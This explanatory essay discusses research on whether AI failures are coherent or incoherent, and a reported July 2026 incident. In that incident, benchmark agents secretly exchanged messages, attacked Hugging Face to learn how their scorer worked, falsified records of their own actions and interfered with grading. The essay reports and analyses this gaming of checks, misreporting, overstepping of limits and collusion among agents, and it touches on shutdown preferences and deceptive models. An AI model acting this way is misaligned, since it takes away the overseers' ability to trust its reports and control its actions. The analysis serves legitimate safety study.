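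Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. To estimate bias and variance, they ran each fixed model at least 30 times on most questions, rather than retraining it many times as statisticians usually do. The variation therefore came from random sampling and, on the knowledge tests, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt.

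### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues did this work in the summer of 2025, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also answered questions about risky tendencies, such as a wish to survive, and repaired real software in SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which automated tests each repair passed. For multiple-choice questions, the main measure used the logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, but both gave similar results.

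In all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Some of the safety questions were open-ended, so there was no correct answer from which to measure bias. For these, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, which also increased with the length of reasoning. Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time they asked it about being disconnected, which is some evidence that it has no settled preference about shutdown, or at least none that it would reliably state.

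Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. One critic has suggested that the type of question could explain this result. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could support any of them, so longer reasoning would scatter any model's answers.

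Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the reasoning budget to make the models think for longer. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If we averaged ten answers from the second model in our example, its variance would fall from 0.417 to 0.042 and its error-incoherence from 0.83 to 0.33. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't reset the world after each attempt.

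### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easiest questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as total error falls if variance falls by a smaller proportion than bias². For example, if a larger model cuts bias² on hard questions from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, its total error falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but its error-incoherence rises from 33 to 50 percent.

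The abstract of "The Hot Mess of AI" emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". The LessWrong writer RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls this emphasis selective. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five question groups and rose slightly only in the hardest. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

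*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. This is weak evidence about goals because, as one reader of the essay objected, an agent can seem less coherent even though it is more goal-directed and reacts less automatically to whatever is in front of it.

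### Networks that imitate an optimizer

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate a program that minimizes a function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

which describes a bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl long and narrow, with 50 times as much curvature in one direction as in another. The program went downhill from random starting points in steps of a fixed length, and the networks learned to predict each step, written out as digits. The researchers then let the networks take their own steps, so an early mistake changed the position from which the next step began.

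Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. In the smaller networks it leveled off at a lower value, because they eventually could no longer follow the path and stopped making progress. Larger networks got closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

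RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from what they were inclined to pursue. A commenter replied that the experiment is still some evidence about whether networks learn the right target before they become good optimizers. But every training example led toward the same correct point, so nothing in the data favored a different target. The CoinRun agents' training, however, was compatible with more than one target, and they later failed consistently. So we can't use the bowl experiment to estimate how often training like theirs produces the wrong goal.

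Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM objects in an essay that almost none of them write grammatical English either, and that developers don't pick systems at random. One of the researchers replied that this was the point, because developers have to work for every property they want. For that researcher, the open question is whether a system becomes a reliable optimizer before or after it acquires the right objective.

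### What scattered errors show about goals

The main objection is that error-incoherence does not measure whether a system has a goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. A researcher replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time.

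That reply assumes the measured tasks would reveal the unwanted goal. A model that behaved well in tests, apart from a few random slips, would have high error-incoherence even if it had a plan for some situation the tests didn't cover. The same researcher argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it consistently achieves an outcome its developers don't want. This is true if the tests include a case where it does so.

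Low error-incoherence doesn't imply a goal either. The first model in our example might always answer B because its training text contained a mistake. RobertM notes that a broken model giving the same answer to everything also counts as perfectly coherent. Some competent behavior is also random on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose each throw at random, so someone who treated one throw as correct would find a lot of variance in a perfect player.

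Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. The revised blog post presents the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Another reply defended extrapolating from the experiments, arguing that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments.

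Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which limits their conclusion. They worry that this gap would come to dominate the error as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. A model that consistently cheats on tests because training rewarded passing them would therefore fit their account.

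### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. During the test, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky argues that training on results removes behavior that goes in circles, and he cites this case as evidence of outcome-directed behavior.

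In an early account, the programmer Simon Willison described the attack as an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who later investigated on OpenAI's premises, had assumed the same. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists this assumption among the things she got wrong.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they started looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, some of them had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check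 how they had obtained it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

Ward and colleagues test for intention by checking whether an agent would still act if some outcome were already guaranteed, and these events resemble that test. The agents attacked even though they already had a way to produce the answers, so getting the answers can't have been their only reason.

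About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. METR quotes one agent that declined to participate and called the activity malicious. The agents that joined recognized that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but they reasoned that the research into cheating would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

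The agents' aim of fooling the scorer stayed much the same for days, but their actions varied widely. They tried to substitute easier targets, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. A measure like error-incoherence therefore depends on whether we compare actions or results.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own passing score. However, many of the agents recruited for this had little budget left. One already expected to be disqualified, and its recruiter told it that it had no score to lose.

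METR's account of the agents' reasons is less certain than its counts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A fixed goal, a task or a habit

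The agents worked toward a result and tried new approaches when others failed. This is good evidence that they were pursuing a goal in this setting, though it is less clear where the goal came from.

A commenter on Cotra's essay suggests that the agents were simply "trying very hard to complete the task", and that they communicated and hid information because that helped. If so, the goal came from the prompt and would have disappeared with a different one. But the instructions allowed only one method and said that agents using any other would fail, and the agents broke these rules in pursuit of a passing score.

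A habit reinforced in training would explain that better. METR noticed that the agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could read. OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, and METR suggests the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers seeing their reasoning. METR also considers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about the benchmark. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other.

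A fixed terminal goal, such as getting a passing score for its own sake, would have to persist outside the benchmark, whatever the agent was asked to do. The incident provides little evidence of such a goal, because all of these agents had the same kind of task and we can't see what they would have pursued in a different one.

Researchers could test the three explanations in a sealed simulation by changing what the agents stand to gain. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the agents believe the prompt.

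| Change | Fixed goal of passing scores | Goal from the prompt | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for showing that a task is impossible | Shows that it is impossible | Shows that it is impossible | May keep trying to fool the scorer |
| An unrelated, unscored task, with another task's scorer within reach | Tries to get a passing score | Does the task | Does the task, unless the setting resembles training |

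A broad habit that adapted to every new setting would be hard to distinguish from a fixed goal. Training records could help explain how either arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced this kind of misbehavior. The August investigation didn't cover that question. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

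### One incident compared with repeated trials

We can calculate error-incoherence for the attack if we treat staying out of it as correct. If joining counts as 1, staying out counts as 0, and 90 percent of the agents join, the average squared error is 0.9. Of that, 0.9² = 0.81 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so error-incoherence is only 10 percent, which looks like a very consistent failure.

But the agents were reading each other's messages, so they weren't independent trials. The attack also depended on discoveries that individual agents happened to make and share. Suppose we reran the test many times with fresh agents, and in half of the reruns no agent made those discoveries and there was no attack. If 90 percent of agents joined in the other half, 45 percent would join overall. Bias² would then be 0.45² = 0.20 and variance 0.25, making error-incoherence 55 percent. We can't tell from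 one incident which of these figures is closer to the truth. The 90 percent also covers only agents that were already using the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

Researchers can measure these frequencies by repeating a task under controlled conditions. They can also change one condition at a time, such as whether the task is possible or whether agents can communicate, and see which changes affect the behavior. Hägele and colleagues could compare short and long reasoning on the same question because they had many independent answers to it.

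However, these experiments could measure bias only against a target chosen in advance, and their tasks gave a model no opportunity to recruit other agents or investigate its scorer over several days. The July incident showed that agents with those opportunities can sustain a shared aim, and that this aim can differ from the one an informed observer would have guessed. A test based on Cotra's first guess would have checked whether the agents stole the answers, and might have missed their attempts to learn how the scorer worked.
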